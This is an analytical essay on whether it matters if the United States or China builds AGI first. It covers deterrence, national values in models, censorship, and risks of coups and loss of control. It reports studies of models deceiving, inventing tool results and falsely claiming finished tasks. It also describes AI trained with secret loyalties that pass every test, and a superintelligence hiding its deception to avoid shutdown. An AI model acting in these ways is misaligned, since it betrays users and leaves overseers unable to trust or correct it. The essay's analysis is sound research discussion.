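Advocates of a national winner can reply that countermeasures such as building new submarines or hiding bombs abroad would take years, while Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence transforming military technology within a few years. This is a fair objection to relying on future defences. However, China already has weapons that an attacker would have to find, and the attacker would also need time to build sensors, drones and interceptors, because a very fast intelligence explosion would speed up design much more than construction.

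In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government may act on what it expects AI to do, even if the expectation is wrong. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and another contributor, warns that such an expectation could lead a government to strike first. A race could therefore cause a war even if Fearon is right about the technology.

I think the main limit of Fearon's argument is that nuclear deterrence protects so little. He says AI could help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a country that has them. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the others could not deter a country with far better AI unless a nuclear power protected them. Deterrence also does little against economic dependence. North Korea,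 for example, is safe from invasion but has little influence over the rest of the world.

A much stronger country can fail to get its way even when its opponent has no nuclear weapons. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and considers all three wars failures. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled attempts to contact them. Outsiders could easily conquer the island, but they would consider it morally unacceptable. They also have little to gain there, so the case is weak evidence of what a superpower would do to a serious rival. Iraq is a mixed example, since American forces quickly removed its government and then struggled to control what followed. Defeating a country is easier than making it adopt your values,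 though the robotic army that Aschenbrenner fears might make the second task less difficult.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States has been the only country with a decisive weapon once before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In those four years the United States also had by far the world's largest economy, but it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, which installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

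This was partly because the United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet army was close enough to threaten Western Europe. But American leaders were also unwilling to start another enormous war or kill millions of people who had recently been their allies, so a weapon that could only destroy was of limited use to them.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was short because others could copy the bomb. Spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American design, which its first bomb closely followed. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown what the bomb could do.

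The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb is poor evidence that an AI lead would be as short. Unlike an atomic bomb, AGI could help its owner build a better version while the monopoly lasted. It might also offer ways to weaken a rival without killing millions, such as disabling its weapons or outgrowing its economy, and leaders might be more willing to use these than the bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War is evidence that a temporary lead does not turn into domination unless leaders decide to use it before it ends. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and American leaders still held back. A country with a short lead in AI would have to make the same decision about a rival that already has nuclear weapons.

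### Stopping the rival as well

Suppose that the United States builds AGI first and keeps control of it. China may still build its own a year later, and some abilities are dangerous even in the hands of the country that is behind. An American AI might be able to disrupt China's nuclear command almost every time, while a Chinese one could disrupt America's only one time in twenty. The United States would be far ahead but still in great danger. Each country would therefore want to prevent the other from ever gaining such abilities.

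Being first would bring lasting safety only if the leader also contained its rival and verified that the rival had stopped developing AGI. Otherwise the rival might secretly continue and overtake the leader, or lose control of a system built in a hurry. To contain its rival, the leader would probably need either an overwhelming lead or an offer good enough for the rival to accept. A lead of a few months provides neither, and a rival that agreed to stop would want some assurance about the leader's own systems.

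A country that developed AGI first could not then relax, because it would still need a way to check what is happening in foreign data centres. Methods for proving that a country is not building AGI are at an early stage. If they worked well enough to protect the winner's lead, they could also help both countries hold back before either had won.

A country could also live with a rival's AGI by making its own power grid, hospitals and nuclear command harder to attack, so that an inferior AI could do less damage. It could also use its lead to bargain without trying to dominate anyone. But if neither side can gain a decisive advantage and both keep trying, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with each side arming itself with military AI and supporting opposite sides in smaller wars. The country that developed AGI first would then have a stronger position, but it would still be in a dangerous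 standoff.

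## Whether AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them

A country's lead in AGI would matter more to the rest of the world if the AGI favoured that country's values, because people everywhere might then rely on a system biased toward its makers' politics. If the convergence argument is right, this bias should be small, because American and Chinese developers train similar systems in similar ways. Nobody can test this on AGI yet, but researchers have compared many of the two countries' language models. The models differ clearly on subjects that the Chinese government censors. On other subjects, differences between companies are often as large as differences between countries.

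### Where national differences can enter

The text a model learns to predict reflects the views of whoever wrote it. Chinese-language writing about Taiwan differs from English-language writing partly because China's government controls the country's media. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training data includes state-controlled media, and that this exposure can lead a model to describe the leaders those media promote in more favourable terms. American models may pick up some of this, since they also learn from Chinese text.

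Developers then adjust the model using human feedback. People write or rate answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters in Beijing and California may disagree about what makes a good answer to a question on religion or family, and they also follow instructions from the company that pays them.

A country's laws can also shape its models. Rules that China's internet regulator issued in 2023 require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Companies must turn these broad phrases into training examples and filters. A company that can be punished for allowing too much but not for blocking too much has a reason to block more than the government requires.

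A company can filter political content by training the model to refuse it or by running a separate program on its website that checks questions and answers. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights and are copied with them, but people who download the model don't get the separate program. The same Chinese model may therefore be more heavily censored on its maker's website than on an American server.

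All this makes a difference between American and Chinese models hard to explain, even once it has been found. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's country of origin combines the effects of its legal environment, data, design and developer's choices.

### Political opinions

One of the first large comparisons came from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked each of 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported. To measure opinions without asking for them directly, they showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer of the description probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

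This method is closer to ordinary use than a survey of values is. Many researchers have given language models political questionnaires, but small changes in wording can change the answers, so a model that agrees with American or Chinese respondents on one version may not on another.

Buyl and colleagues then compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

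This comparison changes both the country and the language, and language has a large effect of its own. The same model assessed people differently in different languages, and these differences broadly resembled those between regions. Some of what looks like a Chinese or American outlook may therefore come from Chinese or English text, which developers in both countries use.

Models from the same country also differed from one another. American models varied significantly on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at an international audience differed from those aimed at a domestic one. The study appeared in a journal in January 2026, but it covered models from 2024 that developers have since replaced.

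Liu and colleagues designed a more precise test and ran it on ten newer models. They varied only whether a political request was set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution about politics can't by itself explain this, because it would lead a model to refuse the request wherever it was set.

A second experiment varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether it would help people act together mattered more. Chinese models were more likely to refuse to help mobilize people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who often leave criticism online but remove posts that could help people organize.

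The result suggests that these models have learned rules about risky topics more than loyalty to the Communist Party. A system that aimed to help the Party would have no reason to refuse to organize a rally for it. But the rules were cruder than the state's own, since the models also refused some requests that only criticized the government, even though they could distinguish criticism from organizing.

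Simply counting refusals is less informative. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models were included. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 both refused political prompts that had negligible malicious intent, and that the country a prompt concerned had no effect on refusals. Its prompts came from existing controversial or censored material, so they differed in many ways besides country. Liu and colleagues changed only the country in each request, so their finding is better evidence of a specifically Chinese sensitivity.

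### Censorship

In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI asked the model a set of questions and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. They agreed with about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as a version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

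These percentages apply to questions chosen to reveal censorship, so they do not mean that a quarter of all the model's Chinese answers are propaganda. But they show that an English speaker could use the model for months and see little of the censorship a Chinese speaker would encounter.

CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a rival, and its evaluation of DeepSeek described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). A more even-handed study would also measure how often models repeat the American government's claims. Still, academic researchers using other methods have found similar censorship, so the basic finding does not depend on CAISI.

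Chinese companies do not all censor their models in the same way. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 10,030 prompts it had used to study censorship in R1. The model clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and their suppression.

Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, but a model can also censor by changing the subject or stating a falsehood. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes all three responses in open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. QwQ-32B refused few questions, but its other answers may still have been inaccurate.

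### Similarities across countries

Outside censored subjects, the evidence for similarity is stronger. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had preferences that were more consistent and more like one another's. If this trend continued, AGI systems built in different countries might value much the same things by default.

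Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Models make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

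Shared metaphors and mistakes are good evidence of shared data and methods, but weaker evidence of shared values. Two models could both compare time to a river and still disagree about Taiwan. The study of preferences gives more direct evidence about values, although a model's choice between two described outcomes may not predict what it would do if it could bring one of them about.

Some of the similarity may also come from copying. A Chinese model distilled from an American one will pick up some of its behaviour. If American companies managed to prevent distillation, later Chinese models might have less in common with theirs.

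### Whether censorship teaches models to deceive

Some people worry that censoring a model affects more than its answers about politics. Training a model to say something false about Tiananmen Square rewards it for contradicting what it has learned elsewhere. The model might then become more willing, or more able, to deceive people about other things, including its own faults. If so, Chinese AGI would be harder to control than American AGI.

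The claim that AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them is partly plausible. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses censored Chinese models because they sometimes state falsehoods about events they have accurate information on. But it also gives examples of falsehoods from American models that have nothing to do with censorship. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it had not done.

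If censorship made models generally deceptive, Chinese models should deceive more often in tests unrelated to Chinese politics. Recent tests have produced conflicting results.

*Four Bridges* (2026) measured how often AI models played deceptively in a multiplayer game, running each model 49 times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, played deceptively in 78% of its runs. Among models from the American company OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. The rates varied widely within one American company, and the Chinese model's rate fell within that range.

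*DecepEval* (2026) gave models tasks in which some step failed, and checked whether they reported the outcome honestly. Each model did the tasks under neutral conditions and again with an inducement to deceive. The table gives the neutral and induced deception rates, in that order, for four of the nine models.

| Model | Country | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 2.2%, 36.8% | 1.6%, 31.7% | 1.5%, 47.8% |
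| GPT-5.6 Terra | US | 4.5%, 45.5% | 11.1%, 27.3% | 5.5%, 84.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 6.0%, 54.8% | 4.9%, 40.1% | 3.1%, 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | China | 4.9%, 27.1% | 2.2%, 10.7% | 33.1%, 94.0% |

The Chinese model deceived least in tool use and coding when it had an inducement. In long tasks without one, it deceived about a third of the time, far more often than the American models. Whether it appears more or less deceptive than the American models therefore depends on the task and on whether there is an inducement.

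DeepSeek's models have varied in how often tests have found them deceptive. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an automated monitor flagged 52–64% of R1's responses as deceptive, although nobody had told R1 to deceive, compared with 8–15% for an open model that is apparently OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the monitor seldom flagged DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash on one of the two sets of questions. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested models under pressure as they used software tools, also reports few cases of deception by V4.1 Flash.

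In the same test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. When GLM 5.3 FlashX and GPT-5.6 Sol deceived, both mostly made things up. For example, when GLM was asked to return an Amazon order and its attempts produced only errors, it invented tool results and return numbers.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) shows how much measured deception depends on the choice of task. Of the seven models tested on two kinds of software task, the American Gemini 3.5 Flash deceived most often on the first kind (91%) and the Chinese Kimi K2.6 most often on the second (99%). The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2.5% on the first kind and 44% on the second.

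In simple games, models from the two countries behaved more alike. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three Chinese ones, on six games in which players announce what they will do and then choose privately. In one, each player says how many fish they will take from a shared lake. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, and most had rates between 54% and 68%. Because the researchers assigned the announcements, these rates partly measure whether a model will stick to a plan it didn't choose. The models' written reasoning usually gave no sign that they were breaking a promise.

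*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents in simulated bidding also deceived at high rates when their instructions didn't mention deception. The models compared included Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi from China and GPT-5, Grok and Gemini from the United States.

These results give little support to the idea that Chinese models are generally more deceptive. They can't rule out that censorship has some effect, because the models differ in many other ways. A better experiment would start with two copies of one model, train only one of them to censor political subjects, and then compare how honestly they do unrelated work. It would also need to measure how well each copy deceives separately from how often, because a model that rarely lies but is never caught could be more dangerous than one that lies often and badly.

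### Safeguards

Values are easy to confuse with safeguards, which stop people from using a model for something harmful, such as writing malicious code. Anthropic's evidence about Chinese safety practices mostly concerns safeguards. If a model helps a criminal because nobody trained it to refuse, its aims are no more hostile than those of a model that refuses.

CAISI's tests of newer Chinese models had mixed results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, and would help develop software exploits, which use security flaws to attack systems. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and attempts to evade its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models.

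In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This does not show that American safeguards were better, because the institutes turned off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their maximum capabilities.

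Open weights explain part of the gap. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, Chinese or American, can remove its safeguards, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no developer can enforce them after that. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed and American companies published theirs, this part of the gap would reverse, even if neither country's values changed.

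Government testing has also produced less evidence than it could have. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been slow and sporadic. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unused for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do. Until 2026, the British institute published evaluations only of American systems.

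### What today's models can show about AGI

A national trait matters less for AGI if later training easily removes it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a smaller model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt about China with a similar one that did not mention it. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

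CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It built the new model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little about politics to copy. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says these do not use Chinese models.

Other attempts to remove censorship have been less complete. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used 90 questions on censored topics to test ways of getting honest answers from two Qwen models, and no single technique eliminated false answers. Albergotti points out that if censorship is easy to remove, so are protections against hacking.

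If developers can change these traits so easily, neither side can safely predict AGI's values from today's models. An AGI would not be democratic just because an American company built it, and a government could end the similarity between American and Chinese models if it chose to. So far, the clearest national differences are on subjects where the Chinese government demands them.

AGI will also need abilities that most of these tests barely examine. Researchers have mainly studied what models say in short conversations or how they behave in brief tasks. Developers who want a system to run a company or a research programme for months will train it by rewarding results, and that training could shape its aims far more than what it learns to say about Tiananmen Square. Two countries that rewarded the same results might get similar systems, even if those systems refused to discuss different parts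 of history.

The studies also leave out whom a system obeys, which is probably the trait that would interest a government most. Two systems with almost identical political opinions could still act very differently if they obeyed different leaders.

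## Whether the winning government would use AGI better

If people can control AGI, and it makes its holder very powerful and obeys the government of the country that built it, then whether it matters who wins depends on what that government would do. People who fear a Chinese victory fear at least three different things. China might conquer or control other countries, or it might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system. Both would mostly harm people outside China. Or it might only make its own government impossible to overthrow, which would mostly harm people inside China.

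### Rights and institutions today

The best-known comparison of political freedom is the annual rating in Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026). The Washington-based group, which promotes democracy, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. It gave the United States 81 points for 2025. According to Anews' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026), this is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, level with South Africa and below South Korea and Panama. China got 9 points, according to the ranking in a Bulgarian news article, Investor.bg's *България е сред свободните страни с най-рязко влошаване на оценката за свободата*.

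Anyone who lived under both governments would notice that difference. Americans can vote their leaders out, sue the government and read newspapers that attack it. China has no independent courts and no opposition party that can compete for power. Its government built a police state in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Jackson Wagner, a commenter under the post by Tomás B., considers this worse than anything the United States has done to its own people, which is true of recent decades but not if slavery is counted.

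The one-child policy is also evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to control. It probably had less effect on the birth rate than many people think, since births per woman had already fallen from about 6 to 2.7 between 1970 and 1977. But the government believed it had the right to decide how many children people could have, and with AGI it could enforce such a rule far more thoroughly.

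But American freedom is declining. Freedom House's score for the United States has fallen 12 points since 2005, more than for any other country it rates as free except Nauru and Bulgaria. It attributes last year's three-point fall to a dysfunctional Congress, a dominant president, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. In November 2026, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) gave two of its eight categories, government accountability and freedom of the media, its worst status, "serious concern". Both are among the main protections against misuse of an American AGI.

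If the United States kept losing three points a year, it would take 24 years to fall to China's score, so the decline does not make the two systems equivalent. But a president with AGI might escape the control of Congress and the courts long before ordinary Americans lost most of their other freedoms.

The ratings may be biased. Anews reports that Freedom House has historically received American government money, which President Trump cut sharply, so a critic could accuse it of favouring the United States or of resenting him. Neither bias could plausibly explain a 72-point gap. A more important limitation is that the ratings mainly cover how a government treats the people it rules, and a government that treats its own citizens well could still attack its neighbours.

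Openness also affects foreigners. Commenting on Tomás B.'s post, Erich Grunewald argued that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese AGI project, citing China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a precedent. Another commenter replied that leading AI developers publish little wherever they are. This is a fair point about research but a weaker one about accidents, because employees of American companies have resigned over safety and publicly explained why.

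### Who would share the wealth

The imagined Chinese citizen would probably point first to prosperity. In the late 1970s the average Chinese person was much poorer than the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, and hundreds of millions of people have since escaped poverty. This is an extraordinary achievement, but it does not show that one-party rule was necessary, since Taiwan and South Korea also grew very quickly, first under right-wing dictatorships and later as democracies.

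If AGI replaces most workers, somebody will have to decide how to share what it produces. In the same discussion, a commenter called sammyboiz thought China would share it more equally, because in the United States the rich have gained most from decades of rising productivity, while in China the government keeps business under control. Wagner agreed that Xi Jinping seems to believe in some socialist aims, and mentioned his "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality. But Wagner pointed out that a government that acts for the majority may give individuals and minorities little protection.

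Some recent evidence favors China. Its government has publicized court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, while the US government has reacted little to similar layoffs by American companies. But the Chinese government may be protecting workers because it fears unrest, and AGI could remove that fear. Equality in China would then depend on the goodwill of its leaders, whereas American voters could demand a share of the wealth for as long as their democracy survived.

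### A government that never ends

The greatest danger from either country is that its rulers will lock in their power or values. One Australian who favours an American lead asked whether that preference was more than personal loyalty. They tried to imagine a future under the Chinese Communist Party's control and judged it on broadly utilitarian grounds, mainly by how well people's lives would go.

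They conceded that in a future with trillions of people, persecution of today's minorities, however terrible, might be a small part of the total. They also conceded that a government no one could overthrow might allow freer speech, as Scott Alexander also argued. A superintelligence might also plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrial campaign, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. The average person's life might therefore be fairly good. The Australian was least sure about free speech, because entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control and freedom to speak is worth less if it can't change anything.

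They worried mainly that such a future would be much worse than the best one possible. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, usually because somebody argued for an idea that most people found strange. If today's moral beliefs still contain serious mistakes, a government that prevents such arguments might make the mistakes permanent. It might, for example, create vast numbers of conscious digital minds and never ask whether it was mistreating them. The Australian thinks a liberal democracy would be more likely to notice such a mistake, although American factory farming gives some reason for doubt.

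This argument is about China's government, not its culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture, and Investor.bg lists Taiwan's freedom score as 93, 12 points higher than the United States' score.

Open debate would not necessarily lead to kinder values. Researchers recently asked people in several countries whether they agreed with statements about extreme punishment, such as that they would create a system to make deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed such statements. The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the original participants, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, and a critic suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still less reliable. The result counts slightly against China, but it also suggests that about one in ten Americans might want AGI to create such a system.

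One reader objected that the comparison treats today's Chinese leadership as permanent, even though its outlook has changed enormously several times in the past century. Powerful AI might change it again, just as economic growth did. This is a good objection if AGI spreads slowly and leaders continue to come and go. But China's market reforms began only after Mao died in 1976 and his rivals took over. AGI might keep a ruler alive much longer, defeat every rival, or carry out the ruler's instructions after death. If it removed these usual causes of change, China's past shifts would be poor evidence that its leadership's outlook would change again.

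The same problem applies to the United States. Timothy Chan asked which party would be in office when AGI arrived, and whether AI systems would follow the exact text of the Constitution or its spirit. The text has loopholes, so a system that followed it rigidly might help a president exploit them. He also pointed out that even an unlikely event becomes almost certain to happen over a long enough time. If a constitution has a 99% chance of surviving each four-year term, its chance of surviving 459 terms, or about 1,800 years, is less than 1%.

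A dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapsing every four years would be just as unlikely to survive. But if AGI makes dictatorships much harder to remove, a democracy could still become a dictatorship but could hardly ever change back. An American victory would then protect freedom in the long run only if someone found a way to keep the government open to change and prevent anyone from ending that openness.

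### How a few people could seize power

People planning a coup normally need help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, described three ways AI could remove this need.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader, such as the robotic army that Aschenbrenner fears. A president who had equipped the army with such robots and then lost an election could order them to surround Congress.

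AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An engineer or a company's chief executive might train a system to behave normally in every test but to help him or her when an opportunity came. If that system helped to design the next generation, it could pass on the loyalty. The government might buy the new systems for its armed forces without suspecting anything.

Finally, a small group could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. Someone with millions of copies of an expert strategist, hacker and weapons designer would have more skilled help than most governments do. This could happen inside a company if its best system was still secret, or inside a government project that only a few officials knew about.

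These methods can be combined, and none of them needs a misaligned AI. Better alignment makes the first two easier, because the plotters need systems that reliably do what they want.

American checks and balances might not survive AGI, because they depend on people's cooperation. A judge can rule that the president has broken the law, but officers have to enforce the ruling. Congress can refuse to pay for a project, but an AGI project might earn its own money. Journalists rely on insiders who are willing to talk, and a laboratory that has replaced most of its researchers with AI has fewer insiders. JenniferRM, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, argued that a culture of law and freedom restrains even President Trump's most loyal subordinates. This may be true, but the restraint would disappear if AI systems replaced the subordinates.

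The checks would be more likely to hold if people prepared them beforehand. Katzke and Futerman considered one protection, an AI that puts the constitution above its operators' orders. Independent inspectors could also check AI systems for secret loyalties, and several institutions could share access to the most capable systems so that no single leader had a monopoly. The United States has an advantage because Congress, courts, companies and voters can all still demand such protections, but they would have to act before a coup became possible.

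China's leaders would probably want AI to obey the Party, and Xi in particular. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody dares to disagree with Xi in policy meetings. So while obedience to one leader would be a failure of the American system, it is close to how the Chinese system is already supposed to work. The Party would still fear secret loyalties in its AI, and might search for them more thoroughly than American officials would.

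A coup would therefore destroy more in the United States than in China, and this risk reduces the expected advantage of an American victory. In the earlier example, a safe American victory was worth 100 and a safe Chinese one 60. If an American victory had a 50% chance of ending in a coup, and the dictatorship was also worth 60, the expected value of an American victory would fall to 80, halving its advantage. If the dictatorship was worth only 20, the advantage would disappear. These calculations leave out a Chinese coup, which might produce a ruler better or worse than the present one.

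A coup could also make humans more likely to lose control of AI. The plotters would have to trust their systems with weapons and secrets, and could not easily ask ordinary staff to check what the systems were doing. A system with goals of its own might exploit this to pursue them.

One commenter under the post by Tomás B. imagined an obedient AGI strengthening democracy by finding a fairer way than elections to combine people's preferences, which would give them more influence. The commenter sanyer replied that no voting system is perfect, so the AGI would still have to decide which democratic principles mattered most, and that whoever controlled it would probably not want to share that control. The second objection is more serious, because an AGI could help improve democracy only if the people in charge wanted it to.

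### Who would stop a dangerous system

The Communist Party's determination to keep power might make it quicker than an American government to stop a superintelligence that escaped human control, because such a system would be the greatest threat the Party had ever faced. If so, someone who thinks the Party cares only about power should trust it more to prevent an AI takeover.

Shih provides most of the evidence. He told Patel about a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whose responsibilities include science, technology and cybersecurity. Ding said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih thinks the Party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to overthrow it. He expects the Party to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has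 such a team, but he infers this from how the Party manages the internet, where every major Chinese company has one.

His example of an emergency also shows how limited these brakes may be. If an AI began producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it, the team would have to shut it down. A superintelligence planning to escape would have every reason to avoid such an obvious offence. The Party would need people who could detect its deception while they could still turn it off. The brakes would also do little to protect foreigners from a system that was loyal to the Party but dangerous to everyone else.

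Patel pointed out that China's first reaction to DeepSeek's success was excitement. Large companies adopted its models as fast as they could, and Xi met its founder and called for faster technological progress. Shih himself says Xi cares a great deal about winning the competition with the United States. If Chinese leaders believed that stopping would mean losing, they might hesitate to stop for the same reasons as American leaders.

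Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, is more hopeful. According to a forum commenter's account of his interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, Hinton met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of AI takeover very seriously, and came away thinking that China was more likely than the United States to act. One politician's private concern is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the Party would do.

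The usual reply is that authoritarian governments often learn about danger too late because they punish people who report it. Soviet secrecy made the Chernobyl disaster worse. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from people who were starving. A Chinese engineer who discovered that the country's best model was deceiving its testers would have to tell a superior, who might have promised the leadership a success. If the superior ignored the warning, the engineer could go to prison for making it public.

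Shih's account supports this worry. He told Patel that Xi promotes some officials with poor records, perhaps because they depend on him. One of them, He Lifeng, became a vice premier after helping to create an enormous property bubble in Tianjin, where a district the size of Manhattan is full of empty office buildings. An official chosen for loyalty may be reluctant to tell Xi that the race has to stop.

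An American engineer can take a warning to a journalist, a court or a member of Congress. That makes it more likely to become public, but does not mean anyone will act on it. In 2023 many prominent researchers asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the companies carried on. Polls have repeatedly found that Americans distrust AI, but Congress has done little to restrict it.

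China can probably stop a system faster once its leaders are convinced, but the United States is more likely to find out that a system needs stopping. A government's ability to give immediate orders matters more when a system suddenly behaves in an alarming way that everyone can see, while free speech matters more when the warning signs are subtle and experts disagree about them.

Much would also depend on the individual leader. Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared than recent American leaders, because Chinese experts constantly brief the top leadership. Patel replied that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a bad leader. That would help greatly over many years, but perhaps not in a crisis lasting a weekend.

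### Americans, Chinese citizens and everyone else

Americans have the clearest reason to prefer an American victory. They would keep some influence over the government that controlled AGI, unless a coup took that influence away, and they would avoid domination by a foreign state. In the discussion under Tomás B.'s post, even Afterimage, who doubted that an American victory would help foreigners, thought it would be better for Americans.

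Whether Chinese citizens would be better off if the United States won depends on what it did afterward. If it stayed out of China's affairs, as Aschenbrenner proposes, the Party would remain in charge. If free information weakened the Party, as Amodei hopes, many Chinese people might gain enormously from a government like Taiwan's, but they might instead get years of disorder or a government that served American interests. If China won, its citizens would probably be richer and safe from foreign control, but they might never be able to change their government.

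People in other countries have to consider how the two countries behave abroad, where the American record is much worse than it is at home. The United States helped to overthrow elected leaders in Iran, Guatemala and Congo. In 1965 it supported the Indonesian army during a massacre of 500,000 to 1 million people accused of being communists. The United States has more than 700 foreign military bases, whereas China officially has one, in Djibouti. China spends about 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, compared with about 3.4% for the United States.

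China's restraint may partly reflect a lack of opportunity, since until recently it could not easily send an army across an ocean. Closer to home, it fought in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, clashed with the Soviet Union in 1969, and threatens Taiwan today. A European in 1895 might have thought the United States harmless because it had a small army and seldom left its own continent, but that soon proved wrong. We can't predict how a country would behave with AGI from how it behaved when it was weak.

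The two countries also describe their roles differently. In *On China*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote that the United States feels obliged to spread its values, while China does not claim that its institutions suit anyone else. A victorious China might therefore leave distant countries alone if they respected its interests. The United States, if it won, might spread political freedom or use freedom as an excuse to interfere. It is now doing less to spread freedom than it used to. Freedom House reports that in 2025 the administration cancelled most foreign aid programmes and refrained from condemning fraudulent elections.

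David Manheim and the AI researcher Neel Nanda disagreed about how to weigh this history. Manheim thought the Great Leap Forward was a poor guide to the future because Mao's government had meant well, whereas American policy in South America had often been selfish. Nanda replied that a government that causes great harm by accident may do so again, and that he cared about the harm. AGI gives Manheim's view some support, because good advice from an AGI could prevent mistakes more easily than it could change selfish aims. But the advice would help only if the leader listened, and the Great Leap Forward continued partly because Mao punished its critics.

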